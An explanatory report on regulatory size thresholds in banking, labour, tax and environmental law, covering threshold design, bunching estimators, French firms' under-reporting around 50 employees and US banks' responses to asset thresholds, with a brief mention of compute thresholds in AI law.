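# Size thresholds in finance, platform and environmental law, and what they teach about AI regulation

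## What is a size threshold, and why do laws use one?

A size threshold is a number in a law above which a firm, service, deal or plant takes on extra duties. Those below it face lighter rules or none. Such thresholds are common in banking, merger control, labour, tax, online platform and environmental law.

In the United States, the main size threshold for a bank holding company (the parent company of one or more banks) is $250 billion in assets. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* requires the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to set tougher rules for companies at or above that size on capital (their cushion against losses) and liquidity (their ready cash). Each company must also file a plan for how it could fail in an orderly way, and the Federal Reserve tests each year whether it could absorb the losses of a severe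 downturn.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large". It must then assess every year the risks its service creates for society, act to reduce them and pay for an outside audit.

Under the Clean Air Act, an American factory or power plant able to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year is normally a "major source". *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) reports that major sources face tighter emission limits, more frequent permit renewals and more enforcement. Where the air already fails federal requirements, they may also have to buy offsets, which are emission cuts at other plants.

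Laws on artificial intelligence now use size thresholds too, based on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP), revenue and user numbers. These laws are new, so most of the evidence on how firms respond to a threshold, and on how well it lasts, comes from older fields of law.

### The parts of a threshold

Whoever drafts a threshold has seven things to settle, and the number is only one of them.

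The measured quantity is what the threshold counts. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), cites a 1981 survey in which employees, revenue, assets and market share were the most common choices, though some US regulations counted shareholders or energy use. Bradford advises counting a quantity that the regulation's benefits increase with, such as hours of work for a minimum wage or tons of discharge for a pollution law. If that quantity is hard to measure, a proxy such as a factory's sales may do. The Clean Air Act counts a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit in a year at full capacity, given any enforceable limits. Consultants and regulators calculate this unit by unit from the plant's design.

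The level of a threshold may also differ from place to place. The Clean Air Act's 100-ton threshold drops to 25 tons in some areas with very poor air, and to 10 tons in the air district around Los Angeles.

The period over which size is measured affects which firms a threshold covers. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law on lending in poorer neighbourhoods, regulators examine a "small bank" more lightly. For 2026, the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, and the Federal Reserve define this as a bank with less than $1.649 billion in assets on 31 December of either of the two previous years. A bank therefore loses the lighter treatment only after ending two consecutive years at or above that amount. Measuring size on a single date also allows window dressing, in which a firm shrinks for that date and grows back afterwards.

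An aggregation rule combines the sizes of related firms, units or projects before the threshold is applied. Without one, a company with 60 workers could get under a threshold by splitting on paper into three companies with 20 each. For banks, the word "consolidated" in "total consolidated assets" serves as an aggregation rule, since a parent company has to count its subsidiaries' assets with its own. These rules are hard to draft because a narrow one still lets companies avoid the threshold by splitting, while a wide one groups together companies that share little more than an investor.

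A law may impose all its duties at one threshold or add them in steps, as US banking law does. A bank holding company with publicly traded shares must have a risk committee once it has $50 billion in assets. At $100 billion, the Federal Reserve may apply tougher requirements to a company if it finds good reason to, and at $250 billion it must.

A firm above the threshold also needs a way to stop being covered, but lawmakers sometimes prevent it from doing so by shrinking. Under a 2018 amendment to U.S. law, a bank holding company that regulators have identified as important to the global financial system is treated as having $250 billion in assets, even if its actual assets fall below that figure.

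Finally, the law needs a way to change the number. Congress had to pass an act in 2018 to raise the main bank threshold from $50 billion to its present level. The small-bank threshold changes every January with a consumer price index, without a vote.

### Why legislators choose a number

Congress could have told the Federal Reserve to be stricter with any bank whose failure would endanger the financial system, without specifying a size. Lawyers call an open instruction like this a standard, and a fixed line such as $250 billion a rule.

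*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes the two by when the law's content is settled. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency settles what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to make, and standards tend to cost more to use, both for people who must work out how to behave and for the official who judges them later. A legislature that picks a number has to study the banking industry once. Under a standard, every mid-sized bank would need advice on which side it falls, and its supervisors would need to form their own view. The case for a number is stronger when more firms face the question and when they face it more often. Kaplow also argues that people who can cheaply find out how a rule applies to them are more likely to behave as the law intends.

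A numerical threshold also limits officials' discretion. An official who may choose which firms to burden can play favourites, which gives every firm a reason to lobby. A threshold removes that choice, but it does not end the lobbying. In *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper critical of thresholds in financial law, published by an institute with corporate donors, Zywicki (2026) complains that firms lobby over where the line goes instead. Zywicki still grants that clear lines are simple to run and let agencies use scarce staff on the cases that matter most.

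Size thresholds are imprecise. A $250 billion threshold automatically covers a cautious bank with $251 billion in assets but not a reckless one with $249 billion. Much of this imprecision comes from simplicity, since a size threshold is about the simplest rule available. Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. For example, the rule regulators use to identify globally important banks is a formula that combines size with factors such as cross-border business and ties to other financial firms.

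### The case for exempting small firms

The usual argument for lighter rules on small firms starts from fixed costs. Someone has to read the regulation and set up the records, and that costs a small workshop nearly as much as it costs a large manufacturer. Bradford reports an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that complying with all US federal regulation in 2000 cost firms with fewer than twenty employees $6,975 per employee, 60% more than it cost larger firms. But the benefits of regulating a firm mostly grow with its size. For example, a minimum wage does more good at an employer of a thousand people than at an employer of five.

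Bradford puts this into a formula. Let F be the fixed cost of compliance, *a* the variable cost per unit of size, and *b* the benefit per unit of size. Regulating a firm of size S costs F + *a*S and brings a benefit of *b*S. Exempting the firm is worthwhile if

F + *a*S > *b*S, or S < F / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose compliance costs a firm $10,000 plus $300 per worker, and the benefit is $500 per worker. The benefit exceeds the per-worker cost by $200, so it takes 50 workers to offset the fixed $10,000. The law should therefore exempt firms with fewer than 50 workers.

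Exemptions also have costs. The agency must police the exemption as well as the regulation, firms must find out whether they qualify, and some will waste resources trying to qualify. If these costs come to $2,000 for each exempt firm, the cut-off in the example falls to 40 workers, and if they come to $10,000, there should be no exemption.

Most of the studies that Bradford reviews find that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. In a prominent exception, Brock and Evans (1986) found no substantial economies of scale in pollution control, but they suggested that small firms' existing exemptions might explain the result.

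The link between size and benefit is more open to dispute. Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, has argued that small businesses cause more than their share of the wrongs that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that this lowers the cut-off but doesn't remove it, because regulating a tiny firm still has a fixed cost and brings almost no benefit. That is true only where harm shrinks with size. A two-person laboratory that stores a dangerous pathogen is small by the usual measures, but his argument is no reason to exempt it.

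A firm exempt from one law is usually still subject to others. Zywicki points out that some US states apply their employment laws to firms with as few as one to five workers, while the comparable federal thresholds start at 15.

### Where thresholds go wrong

Size may be a poor guide to harm. Zywicki cites Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. It had reported about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, less than the $250 billion at which the tougher requirements become automatic. The collapse is equally consistent with Zywicki's view that assets are an imperfect proxy for risk and with the view that Congress set the threshold too high in 2018. The gap between size and harm is easier to measure in pollution law. Plants near the "major source" threshold emit only about a fifth of their potential to emit, according to data from Ozaltun and colleagues.

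Exempting small firms can make them more harmful. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, observes that harmful activity tends to move where rules are lighter, and cites evidence that a shift of US production to small new plants, which inspectors rarely visited, contributed to worse air quality. Small firms also often lack the money to pay damages and have less of a reputation to lose, so lawsuits restrain them less, which is when regulation is most useful.

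Avoidance is the drawback of size thresholds that economists have studied most. It arises chiefly where the threshold creates a notch, which is a jump in total cost when a firm crosses the line by even one unit. Suppose a firm earns $10,000 a year on each worker, and a law costs $50,000 a year to obey once a firm has 20 workers. The firm makes $190,000 with 19 workers, but with 20 it makes $200,000 less $50,000, or $150,000. It would need 24 workers to make $190,000 again, so an owner with enough work for 21 people makes more by stopping at 19.

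If many owners do this, unusually many firms end up just below the threshold, a pattern called bunching. There is often also a gap just above the threshold (here, from 20 to 23 workers). Economists use the bunching and the gap to estimate the size of the burden.

A law need not have a notch. If the law in the example cost $2,500 only for each worker from the twentieth on, each of those workers would still add $7,500 to profit, and no firm would lose by growing. Dividing the duties into several steps also makes each jump smaller, though Bradford notes that every step has some fixed cost. Congress was aware of the problem, and the section of the U.S. Code that contains the $250 billion line also requires the Federal Reserve to avoid, as far as possible, abrupt changes in its requirements when a company's size or riskiness changes only a little.

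Bunching can be good or bad for society. Bradford's formula takes each firm's size as given, whereas Kaplow lets firms choose their output in response to the threshold. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units, each of which does $2 of harm to outsiders. To escape regulation, it would have to cut back to 60 units, each of which would do $3 of harm without controls. Total harm would then fall from $200 to $180. If the threshold were 80 units instead, harm would rise to $240. A firm on the edge of cutting back earns the same profit either way, so only the change in harm matters to society, and firms may shrink too rarely as well as too often.

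In Kaplow's model, higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption, though they are a common argument for one. If a firm would earn the same by complying as by shrinking to qualify for the exemption, the compliance cost it saves by shrinking equals the profit it loses on forgone sales. In some cases the best exemption is zero, however high compliance costs are.

A threshold fixed in dollars also falls in real value as prices rise. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, a figure that Congress adopted in 1970. Zywicki calculates that it would exceed $80,000 today if it had kept up with prices. Inflation has therefore made banks report ever smaller sums in real terms, without anyone deciding that they should, and Zywicki suspects that the volume of reports now hides the suspicious ones.

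Economic growth has a similar effect. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, suggested linking its thresholds for large banks to national income. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that catching up with growth since their last update would raise them by 41.8%. Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that by October the Federal Reserve was planning to raise the sizes at which tougher treatment begins. It is also considering adjusting the fixed dollar amounts in regulations that it alone controls every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The $250 billion threshold is set by statute, so only Congress can change it for every requirement at once.

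## How is avoidance measured, and what do labour and tax thresholds show?

Firms rarely disclose that they have stopped hiring, or altered a form, to stay below a threshold, so economists infer avoidance from the sizes that firms report. Their usual tool is the bunching estimator, which compares the number of firms just below a threshold with the number that would probably be there without the threshold. It comes from research on income tax, but it works the same way for thresholds based on employees, bank assets or tons of pollution.

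### The bunching estimator

Kleven and Waseem (2013) developed the version for notches in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*. The paper is also a chapter of Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which sets out the procedure in full.

Researchers first sort firms into narrow bins by size and count the firms in each. They then mark off the range around the threshold where avoidance has distorted the counts. In early papers, researchers chose this range by eye, according to a World Bank guide to the method, but they can now estimate it from the data. Next, they fit a smooth curve, normally a polynomial, to the bins outside the range and extend it across the range to predict the count in each bin inside.

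The excess mass, B, is the number of surplus firms below the threshold:

B = Σ (*c* − *ĉ*)

Here *c* is the actual count in a bin and *ĉ* is the predicted count, and the sum runs from the bottom of the excluded range up to the threshold. The missing mass, M, is the shortfall above the threshold, or Σ (*ĉ* − *c*). B should equal M, because the surplus firms below the threshold would otherwise have been above it. Kleven and Waseem use this to decide where the excluded range ends. They start with an upper limit close to the threshold and raise it gradually, refitting the curve each time, until B equals M.

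Here is an example with invented numbers, for a law that applies from 50 employees.

| Employees | Actual firms | Predicted firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 124 | 104 | +20 |
| 49 | 242 | 102 | +140 |
| 50 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 51 | 59 | 98 | −39 |
| 52 | 66 | 96 | −30 |
| 53 | 74 | 94 | −20 |
| 54 | 81 | 92 | −11 |

The excess mass and the missing mass are both 160 firms. Researchers usually divide the excess by the predicted count in a typical bin near the threshold, which is about 100 here, to get 1.6. An excess of this size would result if all the firms that would have had 50 employees, and 60% of those that would have had 51, moved below the threshold.

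Some firms stay above a threshold even though it costs them money. Suppose that any firm with 50 or 51 employees would earn more with 49. No firm should then choose either size, yet 99 of the predicted 198 firms are still there. Half have therefore not responded, perhaps because they did not notice the threshold or because changing course is expensive. If the same share failed to respond at the other sizes, bunching would be 160 / (1 − 0.5), or 320 firms, if every firm responded.

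Kleven and Waseem applied the method to Pakistan's income tax, which covers unincorporated businesses and the self-employed as well as employees. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so a self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed another 12,500 rupees in tax. The data covered about four million tax returns for 2006 to 2009.

Thresholds tend to be round numbers, and people tend to report round numbers anyway, so some of the bunching would occur without any tax. Kleven and Waseem therefore looked separately at self-employed people who did not report their income in whole thousands. At the four higher thresholds they studied, the excess number of people in this group was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number predicted in a 500-rupee bin. But between 51% and 86% of the people who would have been better off earning less stayed where they were. They estimate that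 bunching would have been two to seven times as large without this inertia.

### What bunching cannot tell

The predicted counts are the weak point of the method. Avoidance has altered the bins the researcher needs to predict, so nobody can check the predictions against them. If unusually many people would have been near the threshold anyway, the estimator will count the extra people as avoiders.

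The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage by which people's reported income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) construct three populations with different tastes for work and income. The populations' elasticities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, yet all three produce exactly the same distribution of incomes around a tax threshold. Bunching therefore shows that people respond to the threshold, provided that the underlying distribution is smooth, but researchers cannot tell how strongly without assuming more about that distribution. The gap above a notch adds some information, but turning it into an elasticity requires a specific formula for people's preferences. Comparing several tax schedules is safer, if people's preferences stay the same.

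Researchers face a similar problem when they use bunching to predict the effect of a new policy. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied older Americans whose drug insurance became less generous once their spending passed a certain amount. Several models reproduced the bunching at that amount but gave very different predictions of what people would spend under other insurance contracts. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds in simulations that, when people cannot adjust freely, conventional methods may underestimate elasticities and overstate the precision of their estimates.

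The estimator also covers only firms near the threshold. It misses businesses that never opened because of the law and any reduction in hiring by firms far above the threshold. And it assumes that reported sizes are accurate, an assumption that mattered a great deal in France.

### The French 50-employee threshold

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up and fund a health and safety committee and a works council, an elected body that represents staff to management. They must share profits with staff under a formal plan and report the details of every employment contract to the labour administration each month. Their liability for workplace accidents rises, and dismissing ten or more people at once costs them more. Workers can also ask for a union representative, and those over 45 are entitled to a formal professional assessment.

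Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, tried to estimate the economic cost of these thresholds. They used tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, though their main results are for manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms spikes at 49 employees, and there are fewer firms than expected with 50 to about 59.

The French study used a power law as its benchmark instead of the standard polynomial. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France, the line drops at around 50 employees and then continues at the same slope, but lower. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would create a spike and a gap but no lasting drop. If there are also too few firms with 200 or 500 employees, the likely reason is a cost that grows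 with every worker.

In their model, a firm with *n* workers produces an amount proportional to *n*^θ, where θ is less than 1 because a manager's attention is limited. Let τ be the cost of a worker above the threshold divided by the cost of a worker below it, and let β be the slope of the power law. The share of firms that remains at each size above the gap, compared with the original line, is then

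T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)).

Garicano and colleagues infer the increase in labour costs from the drop in the number of firms. They estimate a slope of about 1.8 and take θ to be 0.8 from earlier research. With these values, a drop of about 9% at every firm size (T = 0.91) implies a labour cost increase of 2.3% (τ = 1.023). The estimate is sensitive to θ. It is 5.9% when θ is 0.5 and only 0.7% when θ is 0.9.

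The estimated jump in cost at the threshold is surprisingly small. Hiring the fiftieth worker costs a firm an extra fifth of one worker's wage, and each further hire adds 2.3% of a wage. Most of the estimated burden therefore falls on firms well above 50 employees, which are too large to avoid it by staying below the threshold.

The cost to the economy depends on how far wages can fall. If they can fall freely, workers absorb much of the burden through lower pay and almost nobody loses a job. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss would then be 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of that is what firms spend on complying, and the output lost because people work in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP. But France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, so they think it more realistic that wages make 70% of the adjustment. The loss then rises to 3.4% of GDP, and about 140,000 jobs disappear. Workers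 and large firms lose, while small firms gain because labour is cheaper and the duties don't apply to them.

These figures have changed since Garicano and colleagues' 2013 draft, which put the loss below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones. Garicano and colleagues also count compliance spending as pure waste, which assumes that nobody benefits from works councils or safety committees. They defend this by pointing out that pay does not fall above 50 employees, as it should if workers valued the extra protections enough to accept lower pay. They accept that the public might benefit in other ways, for example through fewer accidents.

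Gourio and Roys explain the same spike differently in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*. They model the rules as a one-time cost, paid when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing payroll tax. Garicano and colleagues doubt that the one-time cost matters much. Firms that had been above 50 employees at some point in the previous five years should already have paid it, but they also bunch at 49.

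### How many of those firms really had 49 employees?

Employers report their own headcount in the tax data. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked it against social security records, which list every job in every firm with its start date, end date and hours. When they used these records to calculate the number the tax form asks for, the average headcount at the end of each quarter, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

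The two sources often disagree even where nothing is at stake, because many employers count carelessly. But the way the disagreement changes at the threshold reveals deliberate understatement. The share of firms that report fewer workers than the records show rises from about 50% to about 70% as true size reaches 50. Understating by exactly one worker jumps among firms with 50 employees, understating by two jumps among firms with 51, and so on, each time by just enough to report 49. The pattern is still visible among firms more than 20 workers over the limit. Errors in the social security records could not easily produce it, since they should also cause a jump in firms with 48 workers seeming to overstate by one, and there is no such jump.

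Garicano and colleagues thought cheating was unlikely to matter much, given the heavy fines and the 2,190 inspectors who monitored French firms. But Askenazy and colleagues explain that firms can falsify the headcount in their accounts at almost no risk. Tax inspectors ignore it because it generally has no effect on the tax a firm owes. Labour inspectors concentrate on undeclared workers, and the labour code uses a different measure of size, based on full-time equivalents, that firms do not publish. A union looking for firms that ought to have a works council can see only the headcount from the accounts. Inside the firm, only an auditor appointed by the works council has a right to all the necessary data, so workers need a council before they can prove that they are entitled to one.

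Even with an auditor, enforcement can be slow. In June 2017, eight years after the workers first sued, France's highest civil court settled whether a firm should have had a profit-sharing plan in 2005. The council's auditor had counted 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer had counted 49.98. Their counts for two other months differed by similar fractions. The court sided with the auditor.

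Firms that understate their size seem to escape the duties. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a short companion paper, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) report that the share of firms with a works council jumps from around 25% to 60% when declared size passes 49. The share shows practically no jump when true full-time-equivalent size, the legal measure, passes 49. Payments from profit-sharing plans follow the same pattern.

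This changes the cost estimate in two ways. First, if a firm that reports 49 employees really has 53, the threshold has not stopped it from growing, and the economy has not lost the output of the four unreported workers. Second, more than half of the firms with about 70 full-time-equivalent workers had not sent in a report of a works council election. Firms that ignore a duty do not bear its cost, but Garicano and colleagues assumed that firms above the threshold obey the law and pay for it.

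The 2.3% labour cost estimate is harder to dismiss than the spike, because it rests mainly on the drop in the number of larger firms. Garicano and colleagues obtained similar estimates from social security data, where the spike is much fainter. Askenazy and colleagues' graphs of true size run only from 30 to 70 employees, a range so short that a 9% drop would be easy to miss. They offer no cost estimate of their own, but they accept that the duties must cost something, or at least that managers think so, since otherwise managers would have no reason to misreport their firm's size. A manager may dislike sharing power with a works council even if the council does the firm no harm.

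Askenazy and colleagues have evidence that the cost is modest. Firms that declare 40 to 49 employees make about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for firms that declare 50 or more, a difference of €55,000 for a firm of 50. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing, and argue that much of it is a transfer from owners to workers rather than a loss to the economy. Their calculation appears to contain an error. They put a council's budget at 0.2% of payroll, or €29,000 for a firm of 50, which would require an average salary of €290,000. With their own figure of about €20 for an hour of labour, the budget would be closer to €3,000. The two duties would then explain roughly €30,000, or a little over half of the difference in profit.

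Growth rates also suggest a small effect. Firms that declare 49 employees are two to three times as likely as firms above the threshold to declare no change the following year, but in the social security records they grow as fast as the others. The one sign of a real response is that true headcounts vary slightly less from year to year just below the threshold than just above it. Firms that understate their size had been growing faster than firms that do not, so comparing the two groups cannot show how the threshold affected either.

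### Telling shrinkage, splitting and false reports apart

A firm can stay below a threshold by remaining small, splitting into several smaller firms or under-reporting its size. All three create the same spike in the number of firms just below the threshold, but only remaining small reduces output much. A firm that under-reports its size is as productive as before, but it deprives its workers of the protections that apply above the threshold.

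The best way to detect false reports is to find a second record of the same quantity that the firm has little reason to falsify, as Askenazy and colleagues did. Indirect evidence such as investment per worker can mislead, because a firm that hides four of its workers will also appear to invest more per worker and to be more productive. Garicano and colleagues use this evidence to argue that the response must be partly real, since investment per worker rises just below 50 employees and, they say, firms have no motive to lie about investment. Their finding that annual hours per worker rise by about 3.6% just below the threshold is better evidence, as long as the count of workers also comes from the payroll records.

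Ownership data can show whether firms split to stay below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues separated independent firms from members of larger business groups and found the break at 50 employees in both. Independent firms have no sister companies to which they could move staff, so splitting cannot account for the whole pattern. The break became less pronounced when they combined the subsidiaries in each group, which suggests that some groups divide themselves to stay below the line. They also found no wave of new firms with 45 to 49 employees, which splitting might create.

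A law can also help to distinguish lying from producing less if it changes the reward for lying much more than the reward for producing less. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis uses one such tax in Pakistan. Most companies there owed the higher of 35% of their profits and 0.5% of their turnover. A company whose profits were below 1.43% of turnover therefore paid tax on turnover and could not reduce it by exaggerating its costs, but the switch between the two taxes barely affected the incentive to produce.

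Companies nevertheless bunched heavily at 1.43%, with an excess of 4.4 times the predicted count. The bunching disappeared when the government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, and it moved to the new switching point of 2.86% when the government doubled the rate in 2010. Changes in real output alone could explain the bunching only if the elasticity of output were 133, which is absurd, so false reporting is a much more plausible explanation. The estimates imply that taxing companies on profits at 35%, rather than on turnover, increased evasion by an amount equal to about two-thirds of their taxable profits. Bunching was also greater among small companies and retailers, which can hide their activity more easily.

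That threshold applied to profit margins rather than size, but the same test would work for a size threshold if a government changed how it checked the numbers without changing the duties. If the spike shrank after better checks while payrolls stayed the same, false reports would have caused it.

### France's 2019 reform

In 2015, a French firm had to organise a works council election once it had employed 50 people in any 12 months of the previous three years. It had to share profits once it had employed 50 people in any six months of one financial year. The PACTE law of 2019 delayed some duties, including profit sharing, until a firm has been above the threshold for five consecutive years. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of the change justified it by citing research such as that of Garicano and colleagues.

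The delay should help a firm that takes on extra staff for a busy year or two, since it no longer risks having to set up a plan it will soon not need. It also makes crossing the threshold cheaper for a firm that intends to keep growing, because the cost starts years later. But requiring the years to be consecutive gives firms a new reason to manipulate their headcount. A firm with 55 employees in its fifth year above the threshold could restart the count by cutting its staff to 49 for a year, or by falsely reporting that it had.

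Neither side's data can show whether this has happened, since Garicano and colleagues' figures end in 2007 and Askenazy and colleagues' in 2015. A before-and-after comparison would need social security records as well as declared headcounts, because in the declared headcounts alone, more honest reporting would look like faster growth. Askenazy and colleagues also want the government to use the social security records, which it already collects, for enforcement. The records would show which firms with more than 50 workers have no works council.

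## Do banks hold down their size to avoid regulation?

A bank would find it harder than a French manufacturer to misreport its size, because auditors and supervisors check its balance sheet. But it can grow more slowly as it nears a threshold, wait to cross it until it merges with another bank, or shrink for the one day of the year on which regulators measure it. Economists have found evidence of all three.

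### What changes at each threshold

| Assets | Main changes for a US bank |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | Examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; a cap on debit card fees |
| $100 billion | Category IV: a Federal Reserve stress test every two years; quarterly reports on the risk the bank poses to the financial system |
| $250 billion | Category III: a stress test every year; stricter capital and liquidity rules |
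| $700 billion | Category II: the full liquidity rules; unrealised losses on some securities count against capital |

The $10 billion threshold comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes what changed for a bank that crossed it. Examiners from a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, enforced 19 sets of consumer rules using a 924-page manual. The bank could charge a shop at most 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price for a debit card payment, about half the previous average. It also had to run annual stress tests, which project its losses in a bad economy, until Congress lifted that requirement for banks of this size in 2018.

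Dodd-Frank's next threshold was $50 billion, where most of the tougher rules began together. Regulators replaced it in 2019 with the four categories that the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) summarises. Category I is for globally important banks. Assets are only one of the triggers for the others. A bank with $100 billion in assets enters Category III if it has $75 billion in nonbank assets, off-balance-sheet exposure or short-term funding from financial markets, and Category II if it has $75 billion in cross-border activity.

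### Staying small under the Community Reinvestment Act

The most detailed evidence on how avoidance affects borrowers comes from a much lower threshold. In 1995, regulators who enforce the Community Reinvestment Act began to regulate banks with less than $250 million in assets more lightly. They examined small banks every five years and large ones every two. Large banks also had to pass separate tests of their investments and branches, and to disclose where their small business loans went.

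In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) found significant bunching of banks just below $250 million from 1996 to 2004. They found none there from 1986 to 1993, and none at $150 million or $350 million after the reform, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the bunching.

They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. They compared banks that had $200 million to $250 million in assets in 1994, just before the reform, with banks of similar size outside that range. Asset growth in the first group fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the second, mainly because those banks made fewer property and business loans.

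Year-end asset figures don't show whether a bank stayed small or only shrank temporarily for 31 December. Loan decisions suggest that many banks really did hold down their size. Banks just below the threshold became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject loan applications in low- and moderate-income areas, compared with their other applications. The act is meant to encourage these loans, and other banks in the same neighbourhoods did not lend more to make up for the rejections.

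Cespedes and colleagues also report effects on local economies. Where these banks had more branches, small firms' share of all businesses fell slightly, by about as much as it normally falls in eight months. Patents granted to individuals fell by more than 4%. That drop seems large for a slowdown at a few small banks to have caused, and other changes in those counties may explain part of it. Most research also finds that the act as a whole increased lending, so the threshold undid only some of the benefit.

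As in France, economists cannot tell whether crossing the threshold imposes a one-time cost or a yearly one. Regulators added a second threshold at $1 billion in 2005, and banks did not bunch just below it. This would make sense if the main cost was a one-time expense for systems that any bank above $250 million already had. But the banks that stayed below $250 million earned more on their loans, which suggests that banks above that size face a continuing cost.

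### Waiting at $10 billion

Liberty Street Economics looked at banks' quarterly asset figures between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before Dodd-Frank to 77% in the five years after. The distribution did not shift in this way between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just under $10 billion also became less likely to cross that threshold and stay above it for a year. They did so in 25 of 167 observations before the act and 16 of 217 afterwards.

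The post cautioned that banks might only be waiting until they could cross $10 billion with a big merger. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that this was largely what happened. Banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had grown to at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

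A merger makes sense because it takes a bank well past the size threshold in one step. But waiting to merge reduced the banks' return on assets, and the banks they eventually bought were larger and riskier than usual. A rule meant to bring growing banks under closer supervision therefore also gave them a reason to make riskier purchases.

Studying the same period, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson concluded in 2018 that the threshold slowed the growth of banks below it, while Bindal and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it encouraged them to grow. Ballew and colleagues argue that both are partly right, because the same bank first holds back and then jumps past the threshold. Their own estimates are not very precise. When they allowed for permanent differences between banks, the estimates stayed about the same size but lost statistical significance.

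It is less clear whether borrowers pay for the $10 billion rules. Ballew and colleagues found that banks approaching the threshold cut back on securities but did not change their small business lending or loan rates. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, studied banks already above it, using more than 40,000 loans from the main federal guarantee programme for small firms. Dhasmana compared interest rates at banks just above and just below $10 billion, first for 2006 to 2009 and then from 2012, and treated the change in the gap as the effect of Dodd-Frank. Rates at banks above the threshold rose by 0.5 to 0.86 percentage points relative to those at banks below it. This is a large increase, since the average loan in the data cost 2.83 points more than the prime rate.

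There are reasons to doubt this result. The method removes differences between the two groups that existed before the act, but the bunching began afterwards and could have created new ones. Leaving out banks within about 5% of the threshold gives the lowest estimate, 0.5 points, and banks waiting to cross may be further away than that. Banks that had just crossed had often bought a riskier bank, which could raise their loan rates even without regulation. Dhasmana also writes that loans became smaller and shorter, although neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper's text attributes the rate increase mainly to banks that specialise in business lending, but its results table shows an increase of 0.86 points for banks that do little business lending and a statistically insignificant 0.2 points for those that do a lot.

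### What happened when the thresholds moved

A 2016 Liberty Street Economics post could not determine whether banks were avoiding the $50 billion and $250 billion thresholds, because only a handful were near them. The 2019 reform provided a better test. If regulation causes banks to bunch just below a threshold, the bunching should stop when that threshold is removed and appear below any new one.

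*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, found in data for 2016 to 2023 that bunching below $50 billion declined and banks began to bunch below $100 billion and $250 billion. This shift is stronger evidence that banks avoid regulation than bunching at a single threshold would be, because it is hard to think of another reason for bunching to decline below $50 billion just as it began below $100 billion.

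Several banks nevertheless grew past their next threshold. Siedlarek and Wang conclude that the new framework imposed some cost at each step without stopping growth, as regulators had intended when they replaced one big jump with several smaller ones. But the period includes the pandemic, when deposits at American banks grew unusually fast, and some banks may have crossed because turning deposits away was harder than complying. There are also so few banks of this size that one or two decisions can change the result.

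### What the bunching implies about cost

Bankers have a reason to exaggerate the cost of regulation when they lobby against it, so Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated it from the bunching. They treat regulation as a tax on a bank's profits, with a rate that jumps at $10 billion and again at $50 billion. A bank in their model stays below a threshold if the tax would cost it more than giving up growth would. Without regulation, bank sizes would follow a power law, as in the French study, so they infer the tax rate from the number of extra banks below each threshold.

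The estimated rate is 0.41% of profits at $10 billion, plus another 0.11% at $50 billion. Banks earn about 1.6% of their assets a year, so the annual cost for a bank with $50 billion is

$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million,

or the pay of 52 compliance officers. The method finds no cost at either threshold before Dodd-Frank, or at round numbers that trigger nothing. It finds a lower cost after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

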